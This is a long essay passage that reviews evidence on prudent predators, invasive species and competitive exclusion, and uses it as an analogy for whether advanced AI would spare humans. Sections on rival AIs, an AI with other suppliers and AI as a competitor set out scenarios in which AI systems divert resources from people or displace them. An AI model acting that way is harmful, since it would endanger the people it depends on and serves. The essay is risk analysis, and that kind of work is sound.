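Restraint can spread if its benefits go mainly to other restrained individuals. Suppose two separate groups each have 100 predators. In the first, 80 are restrained and 20 are greedy, so prey stays plentiful. A greedy predator there leaves 2.5 offspring and a restrained one leaves 2. In the second, 20 are restrained and 80 are greedy, so prey is scarce, and a greedy predator leaves 1 offspring while a restrained one leaves 0.8.

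| | Restrained offspring | Greedy offspring | Restrained share before | Restrained share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 160 | 50 | 80% | 76% |
| Second group | 16 | 80 | 20% | 17% |
| Both together | 176 | 130 | 50% | 58% |

The restrained predators' share falls within each group but rises overall, because most of them live where prey is plentiful. If both groups had started with 50 of each kind, the restrained share would have fallen to 44% in both. The overall gain also stops if the two groups stay as they are, since greedy predators keep spreading inside each one. It continues only if members leave to found new groups and predators of the same kind keep ending up together.

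Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, gives the condition for restraint to spread as C/B < F_ST. C is the number of offspring an individual loses through restraint, B is the number its neighbours gain, and F_ST measures how alike neighbours are compared with the population at large. F_ST is 0 if every group has the same mix, 1 if each group contains only one kind, and 0.36 in the two groups above before they breed. Suppose a fox gives up one cub, and the rabbits it leaves uneaten let its neighbours raise four more. C/B is then 0.25, so restraint spreads only if F_ST is above 0.25. Hamilton's rule for helping relatives has the same form. Birch and Okasha (2015) recall the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane's quip that he would lay down his life for two brothers or eight cousins. Brothers share half their genes by descent and cousins an eighth, so saving that many relatives would,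 on average, preserve as many copies of his genes as his death would lose.

Wild foxes probably fall well short of the conditions under which restraint could evolve. Yudkowsky cites a simulation in which selfless individuals had 3% fewer offspring, but a wholly selfless group did twice as well as a wholly selfish one. Both kinds persisted when groups had 25 members and migrants from other groups replaced a fifth of those that died. When the groups were twice as large, or selflessness reduced offspring by 6%, the selfish took over completely. If the reduction is above 10%, selflessness can survive only in groups of about five. In the first example, restraint reduced a predator's offspring by 20%.

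The essay also describes an experiment by Michael Wade, who bred insects in many small populations and repeatedly selected the populations with the fewest adults. The adults evolved to eat eggs and larvae, especially female larvae, rather than to breed less, the result one might expect from this artificial group selection.

Yudkowsky uses the story as a warning about reasoning. He thinks the biologists started with an outcome they found beautiful, in which foxes breed only as fast as the rabbits allow, and then looked for a way that evolution could produce it. If they had asked what group selection was most likely to produce, they might have thought of cannibalism. People who hope that a superintelligence will look after humans because it needs them could likewise ask what that need would most likely lead it to do. An AI that had to make human labour last might do so in ways that nobody would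 call looking after people.

Yudkowsky accepts, however, that someone's reasons for liking a theory don't make it false. He says observation settled the matter, because the predators in dispute turned out not to restrain their breeding, but he admits he has forgotten which species they were. There is now better evidence on both sides.

### Greedy and prudent viruses

Much of the evidence comes from phages, viruses that infect bacteria. A phage enters a cell, multiplies and bursts out, killing the cell. Benjamin Kerr and colleagues published the best-known experiment in 2006, using the phage T4 and the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. *Unrestricted migration favours virulent pathogens in experimental metapopulations* (Eshelman, Vouk and colleagues, 2010) followed it up. The researchers kept many small populations of bacteria and phages and moved some from one population to another. In one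 treatment the migrants went only to nearby populations, and in the other they could go to any population.

When phages could migrate anywhere, they evolved to enter and leave their hosts quickly. They beat slower phages in direct competition, but their populations produced fewer phages because they soon wiped out the bacteria. When phages could migrate only between neighbours, they stayed less infectious and less deadly, and avoided the tragedy of the commons. Eshelman and colleagues traced the difference to one gene, rI. Mutations in rI make T4 phages more deadly and are enough to explain why the better competitors are less productive. These mutants were more common where migration was unrestricted.

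Most theoretical work predicts that parasites evolve to be milder where movement is restricted. The review *The adaptive evolution of virulence* describes how a deadly parasite uses up the healthy hosts around it until other infected hosts surround it, a process called self-shading. If it can spread only to its neighbours, it and its offspring are then stuck, but a parasite that can travel finds fresh hosts elsewhere. In the real world, however, no two host populations are alike, and *Metapopulation heterogeneities in host mobility, productivity, and immunocompetency always increase virulence* (2024) concludes from a mathematical analysis that differences between local populations, for instance in birth rates or in how often hosts move, always favour deadlier pathogens.

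Phages can face a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both gain from cooperating but each does better by cheating. *Social Bacteriophages* (Domingo-Calap, Mora-Quilis and Sanjuán, 2020) describes two variants of the phage Ø6, a cooperator and a cheat, that sometimes infect the same cell. A population of only cooperators would be fitter than one of only cheats, but the cheat always did better in shared cells, so it should drive the cooperator out. Later experiments with Ø6 showed that cooperators can resist the cheat if they mostly meet other cooperators.

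In another phage, ID11, prudence came from a change to a single amino acid in the virus's outer shell. The change made the phages worse at attaching to bacteria, so the bacteria had more time to multiply before infection, and the phages spread further in the end.

Separating populations does not always favor restraint. Domingo-Calap and colleagues report that in the phage Ø2, greedy variants won whenever bacteria were scarce, however the experimenters arranged the populations. The arrangement mattered only when bacteria were plentiful, so it did not help the bacteria when they were rare and most needed restraint. A test with insect-killing worms and the bacteria they carry gave the opposite of the T4 result. Parasites from the high-migration treatment killed insects more slowly and fought each other more inside them.

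Nahum, Harding and Kerr, in *Evolution of Restraint in a Structured Rock–Paper–Scissors Community*, show that distance alone may not be enough for restraint to evolve. They used three strains of *E. coli*. One makes a poison that kills the second, the second outgrows a third that resists the poison, and the resistant strain outgrows the poisoner. If the resistant cells in a patch evolve to grow faster, they crowd out the poisoners there. More of the poison-sensitive cells then survive and crowd out the fast-growing resistant cells.

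The team grew the strains in plates of small wells, with new food and some migration every 12 hours, and then tested how well the resistant cells competed with their ancestors. The least competitive resistant cells came from plates with all three strains and migration only between neighbouring wells. Resistant cells evolved to be more competitive if they could migrate anywhere. They also became more competitive if they lived alone, even with local migration, because growing too fast then did a patch no harm.

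In mathematical models, too, separation can produce prudence. In 1975 Michael Gilpin published a book-length model of predators and prey spread over many patches, and biologists have built others since. When the predators' attack rate can evolve in such models, it settles at a level that lets both species survive, because predators that attack too hard keep dying out along with the prey in their patch. Biologists still argue over what to call this, though the name doesn't affect whether the prey survive. Wild, Gardner and West (2009) treat the mildness of such parasites as an adaptation of the individual, which gains when its relatives do. Goodnight, Rauch and colleagues (2008), in *Evolution in spatial predator-prey models and the "prudent predator"*, argue that neither kin selection nor group selection describes it properly. But Gutiérrez Al‐Khudhairy and Rossberg cite proofs that the two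 methods give the same answer wherever both apply.

In 1973, Maynard Smith and Slatkin dismissed prudence because it required group selection. That objection is weaker now that biologists can describe much the same process as kin selection, which hardly any of them reject. But an explanation of prudence still needs a mechanism that stops greedy individuals from taking over, and the patch models provide one only where greedy predators cannot escape the damage they do.

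### Prudence in food webs

Most of these models have one predator species and one prey species, and they produce local booms and crashes that are rare in nature. Gutiérrez Al‐Khudhairy and Rossberg therefore modelled predators that eat several kinds of prey. They simulated one patch out of many, starting with 20 prey species and 10 predator species, and let new species arrive one at a time. Each new predator species inherited its general attack rate, with a small random change, from a predator species already there, but its success against each prey species was set at random. A typical predator then depended mainly on a few kinds of prey.

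Over hundreds of thousands of arrivals, the patch settled at about 260 prey species and 147 predator species. The average attack rate settled at the same level even when its starting values differed by a factor of a hundred. To judge how heavily predators exploited prey at that level, the two researchers used the basic reproduction number, the average number of offspring that a predator leaves in its lifetime when its own kind is rare and it has no competitors. A predator species needs a number above 1 to survive. Newly arrived predators averaged about 17 in the full model and about 7 in a simplified one, which is modest given how high the attack rates could have gone.

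In the model, a greedy predator that arrives in a patch multiplies quickly on the prey that suits it best. As that prey becomes rare, other food keeps the predator's numbers up, so it goes on hunting its favourite until none is left. It then lives on prey that it is worse at catching, and its basic reproduction number falls to about that of a less greedy species. But it still takes a lot of the food that other predators eat, so it competes strongly with them. Eventually a new rival, a disease or some other change drives it extinct there. Greedy species therefore establish themselves in a patch more easily but last a shorter time, which gives them less time to send colonists to new patches.

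Prudence evolves here because greedy predators exterminate their favourite prey. The prey in the greedy predators' patch get no protection, though their species survives in patches that such predators have not reached or where they have already died out. Prudent predators remain after greedy ones have failed in this way many times. This may explain well why predators and prey still coexist on a continent, but it would give little protection to the favourite prey of a newly arrived predator, particularly if that prey lived in only one place.

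Evidence supports separate parts of the theory. Introduced species sometimes go through the same stages. People brought the American signal crayfish to 44 Swedish lakes, where most populations grew fast and then levelled off. In 41% of cases the population later collapsed, after 10.8 years on average, and didn't recover. Biologists ruled out eels and crayfish plague as causes and thought the crayfish had probably overexploited their food. In New Zealand, Argentine ants had disappeared from 40% of the 150 sites where they had been recorded, and many of the remaining colonies had shrunk to a nest or two.

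Other evidence suggests that established species hunt less than they could. Water fleas in lakes filter about a tenth as much water for their size as copepods, small crustaceans that live in a similar way in the sea. Lakes usually hold more food, so a prudent grazer would need to filter less there. Many sea animals seem to have attack rates barely high enough to sustain their populations. This evidence does not prove that prudence evolved in the way the model describes. Gutiérrez Al‐Khudhairy and Rossberg say that each kind of evidence comes from different species and places, and nobody has counted how often introduced predators follow the predicted course.

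They also considered the problem that defeated Wynne-Edwards's argument, which is that a prudent species can have greedy members. These cheats can outcompete the prudent members when they invade a patch, but this did not fundamentally change the outcome in an additional analysis.

The model also needs to assume that random mutations damage a hunting animal more often than they improve it, so in the simulations only about 20% of mutations raised the attack rate. Without that downward drift, attack rates would evolve to a much higher level, the number of prey species would fall, and eventually all the predators would die out. Gutiérrez Al‐Khudhairy and Rossberg argue that the drift is realistic, which it surely is for animals. So they do answer the claim that prudence cannot evolve, but in their model selection against greed works only if harmful mutations also keep lowering attack rates.

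### Rival AIs and the people they share

Evolved prudence therefore depends on conditions that AI systems are unlikely to meet. Developers try to make each model more capable than the last, so most changes to AI increase capability, whereas most mutations in the food-web model lowered attack rates. Software can also move between continents in seconds, so it is more like the T4 phages that could migrate anywhere. An AI system that ruined the people in one region could keep exploiting people in another. There is only one human species, and it lives on one planet, so no distant population could recolonise the earth if people died out.

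Several rival AI systems would also face the commons problem, even if all of them understood that they needed people. The problem would arise if they used land, power or human labour faster than people could withstand. Suppose a hundred systems depend on the same human chip-makers, and each can divert some of the electricity that the chip-makers' towns live on. A system that does so gains 1 unit of computing power, but the hundred systems together lose 20 units in lost chips, or 0.2 each. Every system is therefore 0.8 better off if it takes the electricity, whatever the others do. But if all of them take it, each gains 1 unit and loses 20.

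A single planner that owned all the computers would bear the whole loss of 20, so it would leave the towns alone. Several equal owners would split the loss evenly, so in this example each does better by leaving the towns alone if there are fewer than 20 owners. The rule has the same form as the condition for restraint among foxes, with an owner's share of the loss in place of F_ST. Ownership and goals matter more here than the number of programs, so a million copies of one AI all working towards a single goal would count as one owner, while ten AIs with ten different goals would count as ten.

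Rivals might also restrain one another, as people do with fishing quotas. Yudkowsky notes that "evolved enforcement mechanisms" change the outcome entirely, and AI systems could presumably write rules, watch for cheating and punish it. People could do some of this too, as long as AI systems depended on their cooperation. Lo and Zhao conclude that helpful AI lineages spread only if people direct their support to the ones that help, which is another case where benefits have to go to those who give something up to produce them. Without such measures, selection among AI variants would favour the systems that took the most.

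Maynard Smith and Williams's objection does not apply to a single planner, since nobody else would take what it left. For restraint to be worthwhile, such an AI would still have to be patient and need the chip-makers.

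## Introduced predators that wiped out island species

Gause's *Didinium* starved after eating its last *Paramecium* because it was a specialist predator, one that lives on a single prey species and declines when that prey becomes rare. A subsidised predator has other food that keeps its numbers up while one prey species dwindles, so it can eat the last animal of that species without going hungry. Much of what biologists know about subsidised predators comes from islands where people have introduced rats, cats and, in one famous case, a snake.

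### The brown tree snake on Guam

Guam is an island of 541 square kilometres in the western Pacific. In 1945, few animals in its forests hunted birds or lizards. Kingfishers ate small skinks, and monitor lizards occasionally ate eggs. The brown tree snake, an Australasian species that climbs very well and hunts at night, probably arrived within a few years. Fritts and Rodda (1998), in *The Role of Introduced Species in the Degradation of Island Ecosystems*, trace its arrival to war material that had been in the jungle around New Guinea since the fighting. Some of this material presumably had snakes inside when salvagers shipped it to Guam.

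The snake spread slowly from the harbour area in the south and had reached every part of the island by about 1970. People in the far north, 35 kilometres from the harbour, did not notice it until the early 1980s. By 1985 a site in the north had about 100 snakes per hectare. Even half that density would have been roughly ten times what biologists had recorded for other fairly large snakes away from water or dens.

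The forest birds disappeared from south to north as well. Residents of southern Guam noticed during the 1950s and 1960s that the noisy birds were gone, and in the 1970s wildlife officers stopped their surveys there because no native birds or bats were left to count. The nightingale reed-warbler vanished from central Guam around 1968. Most of the extinctions came in the 1980s, as snake numbers peaked in the north.

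Guam had 13 native forest birds. Fritts and Rodda blame the brown tree snake for the loss of eight and probably a ninth. Of these, the Guam flycatcher is extinct, and the Guam rail and Guam kingfisher survived only in captivity. A tenth bird had died out for other reasons. By 1998 the remaining three were down to about 50 starlings in a built-up area, a few hundred swiftlets in one cave and fewer than 20 crows. Island Conservation (2026), an organisation that removes invasive species from islands, lists only the starling and the swiftlet as still present on Guam.

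For years nobody knew what was killing Guam's birds, and biologists suspected disease or pesticides. The zoologist Julie Savidge compared disease with predation in her dissertation, *The Role of Disease and Predation in The Decline of Guam's Avifauna* (1986), and noted that bird numbers on nearby islands had stayed fairly stable. She also asked residents all over Guam when they first became aware of the snake. Savidge (1987) reported in *Extinction of an Island Forest Avifauna by an Introduced Snake* that the birds' range had shrunk as the snake's range grew. When she then set out traps baited with birds, snakes took many of the bait birds where wild birds had declined, but few or none where wild bird numbers were stable. Nobody had previously identified a snake as the cause of an extinction.

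Her evidence was circumstantial, because nobody could observe the same island without the snake, but the other explanations fit badly. The American bombardment of 1944 destroyed about 80% of the island's buildings, yet no species disappeared from the forests then. The military used DDT and similar pesticides heavily after the war, but their effects should have been fading by the 1980s. Fritts and Rodda mainly suspected the musk shrew, another introduced predator, rather than the snake in the disappearance of one native gecko. The gecko had also disappeared from two neighbouring islands that had the shrew but no snakes, and it was still common on a third island that had neither.

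The snakes survived after the birds ran out because they also ate lizards. In one type of forest, Fritts and Rodda found an average of 13,200 skinks per hectare in plots without snakes or shrews, and 8,850 where there were snakes. The snakes had wiped out the forest's birds but reduced the skinks by only a third. Much of their food was other newcomers, including rats, geckos and the curious skink, a lizard that reached Guam after the war and became their main prey. Fritts and Rodda think that a snake limited to native species would have had "virtually nothing to eat" in northern Guam in 1985.

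The snakes went hungry between 1985 and 1990. Many adult females died, few young snakes joined the population, and many of the survivors were emaciated. By then it was too late for most of the birds. The snakes also began to hunt by day on the ground, where the skinks were. Their condition improved between 1992 and 1996, and Fritts and Rodda saw no reason they could not live on introduced prey indefinitely.

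### When predator numbers stay up

The Lotka-Volterra equations need only one change to describe this. Prey numbers still change at the rate N(r − aP), but other food now holds the number of predators, P, at a fixed level. The number of prey after a time t is then:

N(t) = N(0) × e^((r − aP)t)

As before, the tipping point is P = r/a. With more predators than that, the prey shrink towards zero.

The earlier values, r = 0.5 and a = 0.01, can be applied per year instead of per month, which suits birds better. The prey then decline whenever there are more than 50 predators. With 80 predators, aP is 0.8, so the prey population shrinks at a rate of 0.3 a year. A population of 1,000 falls to one in ln(1,000)/0.3, or about 23 years.

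The predators lose almost nothing when this prey dies out. At the start, each predator kills ten of these prey a year, which is 5% of its diet if it needs 200 meals a year. If it can't replace them and predator numbers fall by the same 5%, 76 predators remain. That is still far above the tipping point, and the prey population falls to one animal in less than 27 years.

The predators' own hunger can save the prey only if the prey makes up enough of their diet. Let s be the share of their food that the prey supplies at the start, and suppose that predator numbers fall in proportion to their food, without delay. When the prey are nearly gone, 80(1 − s) of the original 80 predators remain. The prey survives only if this number is below 50, which requires s to be more than 37.5%, so predators that get a third of their food from a species can still wipe it out.

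The threshold for s rises as the predators become better hunters. If their attack rate doubles to 0.02, the tipping point falls to 25 predators, and s must exceed about 69%. Subsidised predators can become better hunters without becoming less numerous, unlike predators in the ordinary Lotka-Volterra model.

This assumes that predators keep attacking at the same rate when prey are very rare. Some predators switch to more common food, and some prey can hide. Either can bring aP below r before the prey die out. But on Guam, the snakes ate birds whenever they found them and could climb to nearly every nest.

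### Rabbits, cats and parakeets

Extra food can also lead a predator to exterminate prey it had been living alongside. Macquarie Island, south of New Zealand, had its own parakeet, which nested on the ground among the grass. Taylor (1979), in *How the Macquarie Island Parakeet Became Extinct*, reconstructed its history from the accounts of sealers and other visitors. Sealers arrived in 1810, and by 1820 wild cats were living on the island. The parakeets remained plentiful for another 60 years. A man shipwrecked there in 1877 could sometimes knock them over with stones.

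People released rabbits on the island in 1879. Within five years a ship's captain reported thousands of them, and a visitor in 1894 found the cats "very numerous and of great size". By then the parakeets were gone, with the last definite sighting in early 1890.

Taylor explains this by the supply of winter food. Millions of seabirds breed on Macquarie in summer, but comparatively few stay for the winter, so hunger would have kept the number of cats low. Rabbits gave the cats food all year. In the model's terms, cat numbers had been below the tipping point, and the rabbits pushed them above it.

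The evidence is thin in places. Sealers seldom went inland, so they may have missed many cats in the early years. Wekas, flightless birds that eat eggs and chicks, multiplied at the same time, and Taylor thinks they helped wipe out the parakeets. But the rabbits may have helped the wekas too, because wekas could eat young rabbits and cats could eat rabbits instead of wekas.

*Predation on endangered species by human-subsidized domestic cats on Tokunoshima Island* describes hyperpredation, in which abundant prey allows a predator population to grow and do more damage to scarcer native prey. People can also supply the extra food, as they do for cats on the Japanese island of Tokunoshima.

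A native predator can also wipe out a species when introduced prey lets its population grow. *A Mathematical Model Supporting a Hyperpredation Effect in the Apparent Competition* simulates foxes and European hares, both native, after the arrival of the eastern cottontail, an American rabbit. In the simulation, the cottontails provide food for more foxes, which increases predation on both species. Cottontails breed fast enough to replace their losses, but the hares eventually die out.

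Bate and Hilker point out in *Rabbits protecting birds* that extra prey may cause only weak hyperpredation, or none. The danger to the birds depends on aP, the rate at which each cat attacks birds multiplied by the number of cats. If rabbits double the number of cats from 40 to 80, but each cat spends so much time on rabbits that it attacks birds half as often, the birds are no worse off.

### Prey without defences

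Guam's native animals evolved with hardly any predators. *Global patterns and drivers of extinction risk in island endemic terrestrial vertebrates* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how island species often lose their defences and have fewer young after long isolation. These changes help them while predators are scarce but leave them badly exposed when one arrives.

Almost all of Guam's native species died out or came close to it during the postwar extinctions, but none of the introduced species is known to have died out. This is probably partly because the introduced species had evolved alongside similar predators elsewhere. Fritts and Rodda describe one direct test of this, in which a researcher simulated a predator approaching two kinds of gecko at night. The house gecko, which people probably brought to Guam in prehistoric times, fled 76% of the time, while the native mourning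 gecko fled only 37% of the time.

But the mourning gecko is still abundant on Guam, perhaps because it is too small to interest any but the youngest snakes. Species introduced from elsewhere do not always have a useful defence. The green anole, a lizard that a resident released around 1955 to control insects, sleeps at the tips of branches, where the snake searches at night. At one site, anoles made up 4% of the lizards biologists caught but 52% of those they found in snakes' stomachs. Biologists have not found anoles there since 1985.

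### The worldwide record

In 2016 Tim Doherty and colleagues published a worldwide study that implicated invasive mammalian predators in the extinction of 87 bird, 45 mammal and 10 reptile species, or 58% of modern extinctions in those groups. According to Deakin University's *Invasive predators major cause of extinctions*, they linked rats, mice and other rodents to 75 extinctions and cats to 63. The study covered only mammalian predators, so it left out the brown tree snake.

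Islands make up 5.3% of the world's land but account for 75% of known extinctions of birds, mammals, amphibians and reptiles since 1500, according to Holmes, Spatz and colleagues (2019) in *Globally important islands where eradicating invasive mammals will benefit highly threatened vertebrates*. Newer figures from Zhang and colleagues show that 236 of the 7,569 land vertebrate species that live only on islands (3.1%) have died out since 1500, compared with 72 (0.3%) of all other land vertebrate species. Zhang and colleagues link the island losses mainly to invasive species and to hunting and other overuse by people, so predators do not account for the whole difference.

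Starting the count in 1500 also leaves out earlier extinctions. Matthews (2026) notes in *Emergent patterns of island biodiversity* that people had already caused many island extinctions by then, and that some islands have lost nearly all their native species in certain groups. New Zealand has lost 40–50% of its bird species over the past thousand years. Fea, Linklater and Hartley (2020), in *Responses of New Zealand forest birds to management of introduced mammals*, attribute more than half of those losses to introduced mammals.

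### Which species survived

Some species survived because the predator could not reach them. Guam's last swiftlets use mud and saliva to glue their nests to the smooth ceiling of a cave. Snakes hunt along the walls but apparently can't cross the ceiling. In other caves, the snakes can grip the stalactites, and the swiftlets are gone. Savidge found other refuges for prey only in savanna and in towns, on concrete and metal structures.

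Larger islands protect some species. McCreless, Huff and colleagues (2016), in *Past and estimated future impact of invasive alien mammals on insular threatened vertebrate populations*, studied 2,656 island populations of highly threatened or extinct animals, of which 651 had disappeared. Rats did more harm to some groups on small islands. The researchers suggest that larger islands have more places to hide, as well as native predators that limit rat numbers and have already led local prey to evolve defenses. However, reptiles, amphibians, bats and flightless birds were more likely to have disappeared from large islands, possibly because more people live there.

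Past experience of mammals seems to matter in New Zealand too. Fea and colleagues combined 247 measurements of how forest bird populations changed under different levels of pest control. Birds found only in New Zealand and weighing at least 20 grams increased in 61 of 77 cases, which suggests mammals had been keeping their numbers down. Six other species generally gained nothing or declined slightly. Four had reached New Zealand only in the past 200 years, and the other two are small native birds without a long separate history there. These six apparently tolerate the mammals, and may suffer when larger native birds recover and compete with them.

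Many species survived because people removed the predator. Holmes and colleagues count more than 1,200 attempts to eradicate invasive mammals from islands, with a success rate of about 85%. McCreless and colleagues estimate that removing the most harmful mammals could prevent 41% to 75% of the losses they predict among the surviving populations. On Macquarie, people had eradicated the cats by 2001, more than a century after the parakeet went extinct.

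### Islands as a sample

A defender of the coexistence argument can fairly object that these cases are hand-picked. Doherty's team wrote in The Conversation's *Invasive predators are eating the world's animals to extinction* that invasive predators threaten comparatively few species in the Americas, Europe, Africa and Asia. Australia is the exception. Most native predators live alongside their prey, even on islands. The weka, which helped kill off Macquarie's parakeets, is a native predator in New Zealand. *Effects of a native avian predator (weka; Gallirallus australis) and colony density* notes that native island predators and their prey have generally evolved together over long periods.

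Past extinctions are also a poor guide to future ones. University of Arizona's *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows* describes an analysis of 912 plant and animal species lost in the past 500 years. Invasive species on islands caused most of the losses behind forecasts of mass extinction, but habitat destruction is the main threat today. Many threatened species survive even on islands with invasive mammals. In McCreless and colleagues' data, 79% of the surviving populations share their island with rats, cats, pigs, or members of the weasel and mongoose families.

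So neither the 58% nor the 75% should be read as the probability that a stronger party will destroy a weaker one. But native predators and prey are a selected sample too, because pairs in which the predator wiped out the prey can no longer be counted. Their coexistence shows what can remain after a long time, and a species facing a new predator doesn't have that time. Gause's predators starved after eating the last of their prey, but the snake on Guam survived after wiping out most of the forest birds.

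### An AI with other suppliers

Birds were useful to the snake, but it could live without them. The weaker party is protected when the stronger one declines along with it, early and steeply enough to make a difference. An AI that got 5% of its upkeep from people and the rest from robots would lose about as little without people as the predators in the model lost without their prey. Foresight would not change that, because an AI with perfect foresight would correctly predict that its loss would be small.

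By 1878, cats and parakeets had lived together on Macquarie Island for nearly 60 years. Then the cats got another source of food, and the parakeets were gone within about a decade. Similarly, years of peaceful coexistence while AI systems still rely on people would be poor evidence of what would happen once automated factories could do people's work.

People can take only limited comfort from the ways island species survived. A more capable AI could reach more refuges than introduced predators could. People have no experience of living with anything more intelligent than themselves, although, unlike Guam's birds, they can foresee the problem and prepare. Eradicating rats and cats worked because people were far more capable than those animals and chose to step in. If an AI became more capable than everyone else, nobody could do the same for humans.

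An AI that does not need people may still have no reason to harm them. In the model, the prey population shrinks only if aP is greater than r, so predators that never attack are harmless however many there are. The snake ate birds for food, but an AI would not want people as food. It would more likely harm them as a competitor, like the invasive species in Bengio and colleagues' comparison.

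## Introduced competitors and the species they displace

An introduced competitor can drive a native species extinct without attacking it. It eats the same food or occupies the same ground, so the natives raise too few young to replace the animals that die. Predators sometimes starve before they eat all their prey, but a competitor has more to eat as its rival declines.

Competition may therefore be a better analogy for AI than predation. An AI would need land, energy and raw materials, which people also need. If it took enough of these, people would die even if the AI did not aim to harm them.

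### The competition equations

Ecologists have a Lotka-Volterra model for competitors as well as for predators and prey. Affili, Dipierro and colleagues (2020), in *Civil Wars*, give its general form. With N₁ for the number of the weaker species and N₂ for the number of the stronger, the equations are:

Weaker: dN₁/dt = r₁N₁(1 − (N₁ + αN₂)/K₁)

Stronger: dN₂/dt = r₂N₂(1 − (N₂ + βN₁)/K₂)

Each species grows at its own rate r while resources are plentiful, and each would level off at its own carrying capacity K if it lived alone. The stronger species' per-head effect on the weaker is α, so if α is 0.1, ten of the stronger animals use up as much of what the weaker species needs as one more weaker animal would. The weaker species' per-head effect on the stronger is β.

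Suppose the stronger species has filled the habitat and only a few of the weaker are left. The stronger animals then take up the room of αK₂ weaker ones. The weaker species can recover only if that is less than K₁, the room it has in total, so the condition for it to persist is:

α < K₁/K₂

A weaker species with a carrying capacity of 600 and an α of 0.1 persists easily against a rival with a capacity of 1,000, because the threshold is 600/1,000, or 0.6. The rival takes up the room of about 100 weaker animals and leaves room for about 500. If the rival's capacity grows to 10,000, the threshold falls to 0.06. Each rival animal does no more harm than before, but together they now take up the room of 1,000 weaker animals in a habitat that can hold only 600, so the weaker species dies out. The tipping point is a rival capacity of 6,000.

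The growth rates do not appear in the condition, so the weaker species can't save itself by breeding faster. A more efficient rival doesn't necessarily help either. If each rival needed half as much to live, α would fall by half, but the same resources could support twice as many rivals, so αK₂ would stay the same.

The stronger species must meet a matching condition, with β below K₂/K₁. The two species coexist if both meet their conditions. If neither does, *Phase Plane Analysis on Time Scales for a Lotka-Volterra Competition Model* (2026) shows that the equations still have an equilibrium with both species present, but it is unstable, and normally the species with the better start excludes the other. Such pairs cannot share one patch for long, but *Nonlinear competition avoidance favors coexistence in microbial populations* (2026) finds that both species can last if one moves to another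 patch when its rival crowds it.

None of this involves fighting. Affili and colleagues also model a population that chooses to attack its competitor and loses some of its own members by doing so. They prove that from some starting points the aggressor cannot wipe out the other population, whatever strategy it follows. A competitor that has passed the tipping point can displace the other population without attacking, so it avoids these losses.

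### Niche differences and competitive advantage

*The Struggle for Existence* describes how Gause grew two species of *Paramecium*, *P. aurelia* and *P. caudatum*, on the same bacteria. Each did well alone, but when he put them together, *P. caudatum* died out. Ecologists call this competitive exclusion, in which one species eliminates another by making better use of the same limiting resources. In later experiments Gause paired *P. caudatum* with a third species, *P. bursaria*, and both survived because *P. caudatum* ate bacteria floating in the liquid, while *P. bursaria* ate yeast that had sunk to the bottom.

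In 2000 the ecologist Peter Chesson gave a general account of why some pairs coexist and others do not. It weighs how far the two species' niches overlap against how large a competitive advantage one has over the other. For the equations above, the two quantities are:

Overlap = √(αβ)

Advantage of the stronger = (K₂/K₁) × √(α/β)

The weaker species persists if its rival's advantage is smaller than 1 divided by the overlap. Suppose β is also 0.1 in the worked example. The overlap is then 0.1, so the weaker species persists if the advantage is less than tenfold. It would survive a rival with a capacity of 1,000, whose advantage is about 1.7, but not one with a capacity of 10,000, whose advantage is about 16.7. If the overlap were 0.5, a twofold advantage would be enough to displace it. With complete overlap, as with Gause's first pair, any advantage is enough.

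A distinct niche gives the weaker species a margin of safety, but the margin is finite unless the niches don't overlap at all. This counts against the idea that a weaker party can rely on being different while its rival's advantage keeps growing.

In nature, trade-offs often stop one species from getting far ahead of the others. A plant that puts more energy into making and spreading seeds has less for growth, so good colonisers tend to be poor competitors. Catford, Bode and Tilman (2018), in *Introduced species that overcome life history tradeoffs can cause native extinctions*, simulated communities of 20 plant species that coexist because of this trade-off. In one community, they gave the tenth-best competitor an outside supply of seeds, as gardeners and farmers do for the plants they grow. When the supply was enough to colonise 2.5% of the sites in an empty plot, three of the weaker competitors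 died out. Five species died out at 5%, and seven at 10%.

An introduced plant can also gain an advantage by leaving its enemies behind. Catford and colleagues cite a comparison of 473 European plant species that now grow wild in the United States. On average, 84% fewer kinds of fungi infect each species there than in Europe. The Monterey pine has a tiny native range in California and Mexico, where fires, mistletoe and disease kill many trees. Foresters have planted it on more than four million hectares worldwide, and it has spread from plantations into native vegetation in much of the Southern Hemisphere.

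Catford and colleagues stress that most introduced species never become dominant. They describe the exceptions, which endanger native species most when they are strong competitors but otherwise similar to the natives.

### Red and grey squirrels

People brought the grey squirrel from North America to Britain in the nineteenth century, and it has since replaced the native red squirrel across most of England and Wales. According to *Causes of mortality and pathological lesions observed post-mortem in red squirrels*, reds survive mainly in Scotland and north-west England, and on several islands that people have kept free of greys.

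*Finite element analysis of feeding in red and gray squirrels* describes an earlier collapse in red squirrel numbers in the eighteenth century, when reds almost died out in Scotland. Biologists attribute it to the clearing of woodland, a colder climate and possibly disease. People restocked Scotland with squirrels from England and Scandinavia, and reds were at their most widespread in Britain around 1900. Their numbers then fell, slowly at first and more steeply from the 1920s. The earlier collapse shows that red populations can crash without greys, but this time they have not recovered where greys have settled.

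Grey and red squirrels compete for food and habitat, but greys also carry squirrelpox, a virus that seldom makes them ill. It causes sores around the eyes and mouth in reds and usually kills them. *Squirrelpox Virus* notes that surveys found antibodies in many healthy greys but in no healthy reds, which suggests that few infected reds survived. In one model, greys replace reds up to 25 times faster when the greys carry the virus, according to *Novel Host-Related Virulence Factors Are Encoded by Squirrelpox Virus*.

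Biologists call this apparent competition, in which one species harms another through a shared disease or predator. The 25-fold figure is probably too high as a general rule. *European red squirrel population dynamics driven by squirrelpox* points out that models of the two species have generally assumed that every exposed red squirrel dies, although later evidence contradicts this. Greys can also displace reds without the virus. It is absent from mainland Europe, but *An Opportunistic Assessment of the Impact of Squirrelpox Disease Outbreaks* reports that greys cause reds to decline there by competing for resources. In Italy they also pass on a parasitic worm that shortens the reds' lives.

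In the competition equations, the squirrelpox virus raises α, the harm each grey squirrel does to the red population. A grey that carries the virus harms reds far more than it would just by competing with them for food. AI could also harm people as a side effect, if its industries gave off heat or pollution that machines tolerate and people don't.

A displaced species can still survive. The United Kingdom had about 160,000 red squirrels in 2014, three quarters of them in Scotland, and the species lives across Europe and northern Asia.

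### Why introduced competitors have caused so few extinctions

Introduced predators have helped wipe out well over a hundred species. In *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species*, Pyšek, Hulme and colleagues (2020) conclude from evidence on plants, mammals, reptiles, fish, molluscs, earthworms and insects that introduced competitors are far less likely to cause extinctions. About 14,000 plant species have established themselves outside their native range, yet biologists have not documented one plant extinction due solely to invading plants.

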